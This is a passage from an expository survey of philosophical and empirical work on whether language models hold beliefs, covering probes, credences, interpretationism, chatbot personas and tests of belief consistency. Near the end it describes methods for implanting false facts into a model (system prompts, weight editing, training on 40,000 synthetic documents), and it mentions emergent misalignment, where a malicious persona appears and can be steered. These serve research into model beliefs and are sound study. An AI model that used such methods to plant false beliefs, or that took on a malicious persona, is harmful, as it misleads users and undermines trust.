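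By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the best truth directions do well on accuracy for simple facts, and on coherence under negation if researchers choose the right layer. They are only partly uniform. The evidence is weakest for use, because an edit that changes a model's answer to "Is this true?" shows little about whether the model relies on the same state when it gives advice or makes a plan.

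### Competing answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied how evidence and instructions affect a model's internal states. They were testing one proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires a system to form beliefs and act on them, but they don't claim that satisfying it would prove consciousness.

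They asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?", often after a false claim that the answer was New York, and let the model reason before answering. To see which answer was active along the way, they copied activations into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentioned Paris, they counted "Paris" as present in that activation. The dominance of an answer is the fraction of activations in which it is present. If "Paris" were present in 60% and "New York" in 15%, the difference would be 0.45. These are the median differences for 300 questions, where a positive number favours the true answer:

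| Added to the question | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, without a source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
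| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then strengthened the answer the model hadn't chosen by adding an activation that contained it. Across these two models and two tasks (the other task was working out what a pronoun refers to), this shifted the final scores in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models could also predict whether an answer's dominance was low, medium or high with 42% to 54% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

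Both models gave more weight to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous post, as a believer should. But the post was enough to put the false answer ahead of the correct one in Gemma, even though the researchers used only questions that Gemma answered correctly without the false claim. A believer that is sensitive to evidence should also resist weak evidence against something it knows.

The study's notion of belief is also weaker than the representationalist one. The study counts a concept as a belief if the concept emerges in response to the input and guides the model, whether or not the model takes anything to be true. The instruction to trust the user provides no evidence about France, yet it changed the measured values more than the choice of source did. The measure therefore seems to track which answer the model favors, and that may depend on instructions as well as on belief.

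### Chalmers's generalised attitudes

A system can't believe "Paris", because "Paris" is neither true nor false. Chalmers makes a similar point about research that catalogues the concepts in a network. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The system's attitude to the proposition also matters. A model might represent a war as something that has happened, as a goal or as a supposition.

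Chalmers proposes propositional interpretability, which would explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities. Activations would contain the attitudes active at the moment. The weights would contain standing attitudes, which a system holds even when they aren't active, just as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France.

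Existing methods fall well short of this. A probe usually has to be trained for each proposition separately, and although probes work for belief-like states, it isn't clear that they work for goals. Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 with probes that identify names and countries in a model's activations and then match them. From a short text, these probes could recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". But Harding's warning about powerful probes applies here too, since a probe may combine pieces that the model itself never does.

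Many philosophers would object that only something with a mind can have beliefs or desires. Chalmers responds by studying generalised propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70, although it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. These attitudes can also have contents that don't resemble sentences, such as a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings.

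Patricia and Paul Churchland make the more radical criticism that belief and desire are crude categories of everyday psychology. Chalmers accepts that researchers may need to replace these categories with more precise ones, but thinks any good explanation of AI systems will include something like models and goals.

In 1990 William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon gave a reason to doubt that neural networks contain separate beliefs. They trained a small network to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur". Every judgement used the same weights, so no part of the network seemed to be the belief about dogs. Everyday explanations assume that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part, and they thought this couldn't happen in such a network. The successful edits to single squares in Othello-GPT partly answer this argument, but they don't show that the information stored in the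 weights can be separated as cleanly. Chalmers replies that a system can have propositional attitudes even if its architecture isn't built around them.

Chalmers's proposal lets researchers describe a network's models and goals without first settling what a mind is. Under this proposal, generalised attitudes are easy to have, like the representation in Watt's governor. If a language model has a generalised belief that p, it may or may not believe that p in the ordinary sense. Chalmers treats that question as a separate project and expects disputes about it to be partly verbal, because there are several legitimate notions of belief.

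### Measuring degrees of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that AI researchers usually mean it literally when they attribute credences to language models. They find it plausible that models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive and the usual ways of measuring credences doubtful.

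The simplest way to measure how strongly a model believes something is to ask it how confident it is. But the program running the model chooses each word of the reply partly at random, so the same model may output 75% one time and 90% another.

Researchers can instead ask a question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 replies out of 100, they may infer a credence of about 0.95. The trouble is that the count depends on settings that the user chooses. One of these is the temperature T, which controls how strongly the program favours high-scoring words. If "Fincher" scores one point more than "Tarantino" and there are no other options, its probability is

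1 / (1 + e^(−1/T))

The model gives this answer 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. A setting that discards unlikely words could raise the frequency to 100%. The model's weights are the same in every case, so its credence should be too. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 with no words discarded, because this reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. They still see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it.

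The remaining method is to take the probability of "Yes" after a question such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" Here the difficulty is that the model gives probabilities to words, while credences concern propositions. Hofweber and colleagues propose a bridge between the two:

credence in p = A / (A + D)

where A is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, and D is the total for all the ways of saying no. If A is 0.60 and D is 0.20, the credence is 0.75, and the formula ignores the remaining 0.20.

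Keeling and Street object to this kind of formula because it ignores some relevant information. Suppose the model gives the word "probably" a probability of 12%. That word expresses an opinion about Fincher, but there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 60% chance of saying yes. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers deliberately. They regard a phrase such as "I am quite sure" as a comment on the model's own confidence, and they want to check such comments against its credence.

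That defence is reasonable, but the formula has other problems. A model may give the same proposition a different probability when the question is reworded, for example as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and Keeling and Street see no good reason to prefer one wording. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that their formula would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

Reading credences from activations would avoid some of these difficulties, but Keeling and Street also doubt this method. A probe might succeed because the model has desires that happen to correlate with the truth. Even if the probe has found a belief-like state, that state may only sort sentences into true and false, without representing a degree of confidence.

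## Belief as a pattern in behaviour, and who would hold it

If someone carries an umbrella, brings in the washing and says that it is raining, they probably believe that it is raining. We can tell this without knowing anything about their brain. Some philosophers conclude that to have a belief is to behave, or be ready to behave, in such ways. On their view, a language model could have beliefs even if no probe ever found an internal state for each one.

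### Dispositions and interpretation

Dispositionalists hold that to believe p is to have certain dispositions, or tendencies to act, think or feel in particular ways in particular circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which someone who believes p is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if p and their other beliefs were true. Stalnaker also defines desire in terms of belief, so an observer has to work out both together. Someone carrying an umbrella might believe it will rain or might want to look respectable, and only further behaviour can distinguish the two explanations.

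Eric Schwitzgebel's version of this view adds dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his account, a system that acts like a believer but experiences nothing is a borderline case.

Interpretationism is closely related. In a 2025 paper, *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe it roughly as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The predictions must be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and be easy to work out.

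The best-known interpretationist is Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. People take this stance when they play chess against a computer. They assume the program knows where the pieces are and wants to win, so they expect it to make the best move it can. By this standard, the chess program that kept bringing its queen out early might count as believing that it should, although Cummins denied that it had this belief.

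Dennett didn't think that beliefs were therefore fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every detail. For example, a row of 1,000 dots might have alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with 20 dots of the wrong colour scattered among them. "Alternating blocks of ten" is much shorter than a list of the dots and gives the correct colour for 98% of them. Describing people in terms of their beliefs similarly predicts much of what they do but misses some details.

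According to Zawidzki's *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, Dennett thought natural selection produces the pattern, because it favours good design and so tends to produce creatures that act sensibly given their needs and surroundings. Nothing in such a creature has to represent the rules it follows, just as nothing in a bird's wing represents the principles of aerodynamics. Training could play the same role for a neural network. This makes Dennett more of a realist about belief than Egan is about content, since the pattern exists whether or not a scientist finds it useful to mention.

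In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita presses the common objection that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. For example, we could predict what a thermometer will do by supposing that it believes the room is warm and wants to report this. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett answers that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer fails this test because the expansion of mercury explains everything it does.

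People who don't accept interpretationism can still use its standard for belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that a system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists think this is all there is to belief. Chalmers leaves open whether they are right, as with generalised attitudes.

### From answering a question to having a mind

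Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a bolder conclusion in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which is that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They start from ordinary descriptions of what such systems do. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France and gets the reply "Paris". The argument then runs:

1. ChatGPT answered the question.
2. Answering a question correctly and reliably is a sign of knowing the answer, and knowing something involves believing it.
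3. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions come with desires.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and desires.

Cappelen and Dever treat the links in steps 2 and 3 as plausible connections between mental capacities, not as a definition of belief, so their argument doesn't depend on interpretationism. They also refuse to start from how the system works. They compare the objection that ChatGPT is "just" a next-word predictor to the objection that a person is just a collection of cells.

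The argument depends on what "answered" means. A pocket calculator answers "4" to "2 + 2" in a thin sense that implies no knowledge or intention. If the word is meant in a richer sense that does imply them, a sceptic will want as much evidence for step 1 as for the conclusion. Cappelen and Dever reply that we apply the word to ChatGPT literally and for good reasons. Mallory (2023) disagrees in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* and holds that chatbots' outputs have meaning only within a kind of make-believe.

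Another opponent accepts a link between language and intention but starts from the absence of intentions. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that an output has literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have them. If so, ChatGPT's "Paris" means nothing and isn't literally an answer. Both sides agree that answering requires intending, so this link can't settle whether ChatGPT does both or neither.

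Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that ChatGPT has beliefs, it can be hard to say which ones. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a writer named Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT about some of her own texts. It assured her of what it could do with them, but it wasn't retrieving them. Cappelen and Dever can say that people also make false claims about themselves, and that both lying and being mistaken require a mind. But a liar and a mistaken person have different beliefs, and ChatGPT's answer alone doesn't show which it resembled. To find out, we would have to see whether one hypothesis made better sense of the rest of its behaviour.

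### Block's lookup table

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that seems to refute any theory on which behaviour is enough for having a mind. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints its next line. It would converse as well as its programmers do, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

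Some interpretationists could accept that Block's machine has beliefs. Others could add a condition on how the behaviour is produced, for example that a system must not store its responses one by one. This condition excludes the machine without requiring a separate internal state for each belief, but it concedes that behaviour alone doesn't determine whether a system has beliefs.

A further reply is that nobody could build the machine. Even if a conversation had only ten exchanges, with 1,000 possible remarks at each, the table would need about 10³⁰ replies. A network with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers to store everything it has learned. A good performance in a long, open-ended conversation is therefore strong evidence that something other than a table produced it. This reply helps interpretationists who treat behaviour as evidence of belief, but not those who treat behaviour as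 all there is to belief. A machine that behaved like a believer without being one would be a counterexample to their view even if nobody could build it.

Block also said that whatever intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers. An interpretationist could agree, and compare the machine to a recording, which expresses the beliefs of the person who spoke. A sceptic could then call language models recordings too, because they learn from text that people wrote. But Block's programmers chose all of the machine's replies in advance, and nobody does that for a language model's replies to new questions. Othello-GPT, for example, predicted legal moves even in games with an opening that was missing from its training data.

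### Answers that change with the prompt

Real language models are more likely to fail the interpretationist's test by being inconsistent. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) gives an early version of the test. A system that believes eagles are birds should say so however someone words the question, and should also correctly answer questions about what follows, such as whether eagles lay eggs. A system may pass some parts of the test and fail others, so it can act more or less as if it has the belief.

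Suppose a model outputs a 60% probability for an event but turns down a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. At that probability, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. One could conclude that the model doesn't believe the probability it stated, or that it has no stable belief about the event.

Interpretationists have several answers. People's choices also depend on how someone frames a question, and a person who refuses a good bet may just dislike betting. A prompt can also contain new evidence, and then the model should change its answer. A theory of belief only has to predict well overall. Chalmers thinks that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on subjects where its answers are erratic.

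These answers are reasonable, but they could be used to excuse almost anything unless someone measures how consistent the behaviour is. Goldstein and Levinstein found that language models' behaviour in games suggests stable plans but isn't decisive evidence of them. The debate needed a way to predict a model's answer to one question from its answers to others.

### One number behind sixteen answers

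Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, propose a test of whether a model behaves as though it has a belief. They suppose that everything the model says and decides about a particular case depends on a single number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief that some unknown claim y is true. If the model behaves as though it has such a belief, an observer who infers z from some of its responses should be able to predict the others.

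They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- Medicine: a profile gives facts such as a patient's age, weight and diabetes status, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf: the model reads part of a game in which players have secret roles, and the unknown is whether a certain player is a werewolf.
- Social science: the model reads the materials for a survey experiment, and the unknown is whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

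The model had to give 16 outputs for each case. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a choice on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was plain, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 used three framings, with four versions of each. Depending on the framing, the model had to say yes if the probability was above a stated threshold, weigh the harm of missing a true case against that of a false alarm, or accept or decline a bet.

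Smolin and Wilder used the same probability thresholds in all three framings. In the betting framing, a bet that gains r points if y is true and loses one point otherwise is worth taking, on average, if the probability of y is above 1/(r + 1). They set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

Their model of a yes-or-no decision j is

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

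where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which puts probabilities on an unlimited scale with 0.5 at zero. The constant αⱼ measures how readily the language model says yes to that question, and βⱼ measures how sharply its answer depends on z. Smolin and Wilder required βⱼ to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without restrictions of this kind, one number could encode any set of answers, and a good fit would mean nothing. They also assumed that the number a model reports as its probability varies randomly around z, which fixes the scale of z.

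They fitted these constants separately for each of nine language models in each domain, then tested the fit on the 20% of cases they had set aside. In one test they used the three probability judgements to infer z and predict the 13 decisions, and in the other they did the reverse.

### Predicting a bet

A bet on a patient's kidneys shows how the prediction works. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, Smolin and Wilder also used a version of the formula with the same two constants for every framing:

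logit P(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Suppose α is 0, β is 3, and a model's probability judgements about the patient point to a z of about 0.3. (Smolin and Wilder average over the plausible values of z instead of picking one.) A bet that gains four points if the patient has kidney disease and loses one otherwise has a threshold of 0.2. The logit of 0.3 is −0.85 and the logit of 0.2 is −1.39, so the right-hand side is about 3 × 0.54 = 1.62, which gives an 83% chance that the model accepts the bet.

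If the gain is only two points, the threshold rises to 0.333, whose logit is −0.69. The right-hand side is now about −0.46, and the chance of accepting drops to 39%. Without having seen the model bet on this patient, the observer predicts that it will usually take the first bet and usually refuse the second.

The same z can also explain behaviour that seems inconsistent. Suppose a model is biased against betting, with an α of −1.5 for bets. It is then more likely than not to take the four-point bet only if z is above about 0.29, instead of 0.2. If z is 0.25, the model will tend to decline the bet but recommend screening when asked to screen patients whose probability is at least 20%. The two decisions seem to imply different degrees of belief, but a single z and the bias against betting predict both.

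### Strong and weak models

Smolin and Wilder scored their predictions with the concordance index and R². The concordance index extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, and a score of 0.5 again means chance performance. R² is the fraction of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

| Test | Most capable models | Less capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting decisions from probability judgements, or the reverse | Concordance about 0.8 to 0.95; R² about 60% to 90% | Much lower |
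| Predicting decisions in a framing or domain left out of the fitting | AUROC close to 1; R² about 60% to 80% | Clearly worse than with examples of that kind |
| Using only the number the model reports as its probability | For the best, over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers | A considerably smaller share |
| Matching the stated threshold in all three framings | Close | Thresholds shift with the framing and are often higher for bets |

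The result in the second row is the most impressive. Smolin and Wilder could predict bets using constants fitted only to the other two framings, only to the other two domains, or with both restrictions at once. The best models remained predictable, so an observer who had watched a model reason about werewolves and survey experiments could predict how it would bet about a patient's kidneys.

The weaker models also responded to z, but noisily. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, a higher z made "yes" only somewhat more likely, whereas the strongest models switched fairly sharply from "no" to "yes" at a particular value of z. Smolin and Wilder think even weaker models can have something like degrees of belief, though these don't work as probabilities.

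They tested two more complicated accounts, one that gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one and another that replaced the straight-line formula with a more flexible curve. Both changes made almost no difference to the predictions. They also found that the decisions of the most capable models contained very little information about the truth that z had missed, so z seems to capture nearly everything that these models gathered about the patient or player and used in their decisions.

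### What a good fit leaves open

These results are good by the interpretationist's standard, because the attributions of belief are accurate, cover several kinds of question and can be stated with one number. They are almost as good by the dispositionalist's standard, since a tendency to accept certain bets, give certain estimates and recommend certain tests is the sort of thing dispositionalists mean by a degree of belief.

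The results don't show that z exists anywhere inside the model. Each of the 16 outputs came from a separate prompt that included an instruction to reason before answering. No single activation produced all 16 outputs. The runs shared only the weights and the description of the case, and the model may have estimated the patient's chances afresh each time. z could be steady because the model reliably reaches similar estimates from the same facts, just as an accountant who adds up a column 16 times gets the same total without having stored it.

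A much simpler program could also fit the formula. Consider a calculator that turns a patient's age, weight and blood pressure into a probability of kidney disease, then applies whatever odds the user types in. One number would predict its decisions perfectly. Interpretationists who don't want to credit it with beliefs can use Dennett's condition, because the calculator's own formula explains its behaviour better than beliefs would. Language models fare better under this condition, since no one has a manageable formula for how they judge questions about kidneys, werewolves and survey experiments. But the condition makes belief depend partly on whether a simpler explanation is available, and interpretability research might supply one. Dennett's followers can answer that neuroscience hasn't made it pointless to attribute beliefs to people.

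Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They suggest that their method can help with the search inside the network, because it specifies the behaviour an internal state would have to explain. Researchers could train a probe to read z from a model's activations, then push the state it finds up or down. If the state is a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, the model's estimates, bets and screening decisions should all move together, by about the amounts the formula predicts. If only the reported number moved, the probe would have found something closer to a state that controls what the model says.

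### The model, the conversation or the character

So far "the model" has been the believer, but that is only one possibility. At any moment, a popular chatbot is taking part in a huge number of conversations on many machines, and it may act like a different character in each. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for the holder of its beliefs, if it has any:

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
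|---|---|---|
| Model | A network with particular weights, wherever it runs | Behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | Particular hardware running the model | One conversation can use many machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on any hardware | Can change character partway through |
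| Thread | A conversation, even if one model takes over from another | The new model doesn't inherit the old one's internal states |
| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one character is active | Begins with access to another character's past states |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms behind one character, in every conversation | No memory connects the conversations |

Chalmers favours the view that the quasi-agent a user talks to is a thread, a virtual entity tied to a conversation. On his view, it can survive a change of machine or even of model. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* compares it to the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which runs on hardware around the world but keeps track of what someone has put in it. People don't consider the cart unreal just because no single computer contains it.

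Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs and desires to the candidate that is easiest to predict. They reject the model because no single set of beliefs and desires fits its behaviour across conversations. An instance of the model is more predictable, and they suppose it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any goals its prompt sets.

Jonathan Birch thinks the partner in a chatbot conversation is an illusion, because nothing in the conversation persists in the way a partner would have to. The network runs once for each token, and in his view only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one run to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) reply by treating the characters that chatbots play, and those characters' minds, as real patterns in Dennett's sense.

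Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, answer Birch by pointing out that the network stores vectors at every token, which attention can retrieve at later tokens. Llama 3 70B stores 8 sets of these vectors per token in each of its 80 layers, so at the 101st token it can draw on 80 × 8 × 100 = 64,000 sets from earlier tokens. Some carry states that resemble plans. When researchers gave Anthropic's Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line, which ended in "rabbit".

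This is also Beckmann and Butlin's argument against threads. Suppose a different model takes over just after Claude has written "His hunger". It receives the words but not the stored vectors, which only Claude's weights can use. It has to build new vectors from the transcript, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession. The argument is strongest for representationalists, who think that beliefs and intentions are internal states. An interpretationist could still attribute beliefs to the thread if both models behaved so similarly that one set of beliefs and desires predicted the whole conversation.

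### Do personas have their own beliefs?

Beckmann and Butlin think the other philosophers have paid too little attention to personas, meaning stable characters with coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant. Another persona appears in emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have traced this change to a direction in the activations. They can bring out the malicious persona by adding that direction to the activations, or suppress it by subtracting the direction.

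A third possible persona, which Chalmers calls Aura, emerges in long conversations about the model's inner life and describes itself as conscious. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, a model's activations drifted steadily away from those typical of the assistant as such a conversation went on. Aura disappeared when the researchers prevented this drift. Beckmann and Butlin edited the vectors that Qwen 3 32B had stored during its earlier turns in one of these conversations. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the edit, and a language model every time with it. The persona therefore seems to last from turn to turn partly because the model retrieves its own past activations.

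Some internal signs of belief may change with the persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that a direction which marks claims as true or false depends on the persona. If Aura and the assistant mark different claims as true, it is misleading to attribute one set of beliefs to the whole conversation.

On the instance-persona view, the conversation has a new believer once Aura takes over. One objection is that a person can change character without being replaced. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain, but he was still Gage. He also kept his memories, as Aura keeps access to everything the network stored while it was playing the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this counts against the view, but they reply that Gage's body helps make him one person, and that a conversation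 has nothing equivalent.

The model-persona view counts Aura as a single mind wherever it appears. Suppose one user tells Aura that a politician won an election held after its training ended, and another user tells it that the politician lost. If Aura believes both, one mind has contradictory beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times after different experiences, except that Aura's experiences branch instead of following one another. The comparison makes the view coherent, but the view is of little use to an interpretationist, because we need to know which conversation Aura is in to predict what it will say about the election.

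Both persona views are stronger if there are natural boundaries between personas, but the evidence for such boundaries is still limited. The main study of how personas are arranged tested 275 roles in three open models. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose among the virtual instance and their two new candidates. They also report Jones and colleagues' suggestion that we may count language models in different ways for different purposes.

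### Beliefs that branch

Smolin and Wilder made the choice between the model and the instance measurable. They took 30 cases from each domain and had a model reason about each case five times, without asking it to settle on a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five separate times, asking for a probability each time. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per domain for each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

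The model's answers about a given case were more alike when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different reasoning. If beliefs belonged only to the model, the choice of reasoning shouldn't matter. In most domains, the shared reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a given case. For example, five answers might cluster around 20% after reasoning that focused on a player's evasive remark, and five others around 40% after reasoning that focused on an accusation.

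In a second experiment, they used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 outputs after each one. They again predicted the decisions from the probability judgements and the judgements from the decisions, using evidence from either the same piece of reasoning or a different one about the same case. Evidence from different reasoning still predicted the answers better than chance, presumably because the model's weights and the facts of the case were the same. Evidence from the same reasoning usually predicted them better, sometimes by a wide margin.

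Whether it is better to attribute a belief to the model or to an instance therefore seems to depend on the belief. Nearly every instance of a model will say that Paris is the capital of France, so attributing that belief to the model predicts their answers well. But each instance works out for itself whether a certain player is a werewolf, so attributing one degree of belief to the model loses information about what a given instance will do. Even an instance isn't perfectly uniform, since the other half of the variation arose among runs that started from identical reasoning.

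Smolin and Wilder's method could be used to compare personas, although they didn't do this. Researchers could present the same cases to a model acting as the assistant and then as Aura, infer z from one persona's probability judgements, and use it to predict the other's decisions. If those predictions were as good as predictions within a single persona, there would be little reason to attribute separate beliefs about those cases to the two personas.

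## Acceptance: acting on a claim without believing it

Philosophers say that a person accepts a claim when they treat it as a premise for some purpose, whether or not they believe it. For example, a defence lawyer who believes a client is guilty can treat the client's innocence as a premise in court, work out what else would have to be true, and question witnesses accordingly. Outside court, the same lawyer might refuse to lend the client a car because they believe the client is guilty.

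Someone who watched only the trial could easily think the lawyer believed the claim. Researchers could make the same mistake about a network if they watch it rely on a claim in only one kind of task.

### Cohen and Bratman on acceptance

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen treated acceptance as a voluntary act and belief as a disposition that people don't choose. A lawyer can decide to argue on the basis that a client is innocent, but can't decide to believe it. Cohen added that belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, whereas people either accept a claim or don't. People who accept a set of claims must also accept whatever they can see follows from them. A lawyer who accepts that the client is innocent, and that only the client or the gardener could have taken the money, has to accept that the gardener took it, but may not believe it.

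*Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) emphasises that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another where it is also relevant. For example, people at a shooting range treat every gun as loaded, because a mistake could kill someone. If offered a bet on whether a certain gun was loaded, they would go by what they believed. Bratman distinguished acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. The people at the range really do act on the claim, by keeping their guns pointed away from each other.

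Speakers accept a claim in much the same sense when they presuppose it for the sake of a conversation, as Stalnaker describes. The physicists in Maddy's example also do this when they calculate as if water were infinitely deep.

Following a story is closer to pretence, but it works similarly. A reader who learns in chapter one that the butler is left-handed may use this in chapter nine to work out who wrote the threatening note. The reader chose to follow the story, uses the claim only for that purpose, and doesn't have to make it consistent with their beliefs about the world.

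It is hard to say what it would mean for a network to choose an attitude, but the other marks of acceptance are easier to test. Researchers can check whether a network relies on a claim in only some contexts, and whether it stops relying on the claim when the purpose changes but the evidence doesn't.

### Representing what someone else believes

Suppose a language model is given the text "Ben puts the milk in the fridge and goes out. Dana moves it to the cellar. Ben comes home and looks for the milk in the". The best continuation is "fridge". If the text goes on "but it is really in the", the best continuation is "cellar". The model has to track both where Ben believes the milk is and where it is in the story to get both continuations right.

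The model doesn't have to believe that the milk is in either place, since Ben and Dana are made up. It doesn't even have to accept that the milk is in the fridge. A state that represents "Ben believes the milk is in the fridge" is about Ben, and it can be accurate even though Ben is wrong. In the same way, an astronomer can predict what a flat-Earther will say without using the claim that the Earth is flat as a premise.

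In 2024 Zhu and colleagues found that linear probes could read from language models' activations whether a claim in a story was true according to a character, and whether it was true according to an all-knowing observer, whose view the researchers treated as the model's own. Editing these activations greatly changed how well the models answered questions about what characters believed. This was good early evidence that a model can represent someone else's belief separately from the facts of the story.

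The label "own belief" goes too far, though, because the observer's view that the milk is in the cellar is true only in the story. A model that tracks this view may be doing no more than the reader who remembers that the butler is left-handed. Lampinen and colleagues later found that truth directions vary with the persona, which makes the label more doubtful, since a truth probe may be detecting what is true for the current character.

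Researchers could help separate these possibilities by editing a state. If only the model's predictions about Ben changed, the state would be a good candidate for representing Ben's belief. If the model's predictions about every character and the milk itself changed, but its answers outside the story didn't, the state would look more like a premise the model accepts for the story. Evidence that the model itself believes the claim would have to come from outside the story.

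### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran the most thorough experiments on whether a model believes a claim or only goes along with it. They took 24 false claims of four kinds and tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe them one at a time.

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Bakers should bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) |
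| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ended | 5 | In August 2022 Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| Event after the model's training data ended | 5 | The Syrian government quickly crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

For each fact they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. They then used three methods to implant it:

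- Prompting: another model wrote 20 persuasive versions of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. They kept the most effective one.
- Direct editing: a method called AlphaEdit altered the weights of one layer so that the activation for a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, led to "450°F" instead of "350°F". They split each description into many short claims of this form.
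- Training on synthetic documents: they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact to be true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented documents came to about 20 million tokens.

### Using the claim

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues checked whether a model used the implanted fact in tasks that didn't ask about it directly. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to explain safety rules for heat in commercial bakeries. They also asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

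Both prompting and training on documents made the model use most of the facts, although it used the egregious ones much less in practical tasks. One subtle fact was an invented discovery that traders unconsciously favour prices matching ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a failing trading program, both the prompted model and the trained one used this discovery in their plans. Direct editing mostly failed these tests, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the rest.

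Generality is a poor test for separating belief from acceptance. On Cohen's account, someone who accepts a claim also accepts the consequences they can see, so the lawyer will use the client's innocence in long chains of reasoning too. We would expect the prompted model to succeed even if it merely accepted the claim.

### Challenging the claim

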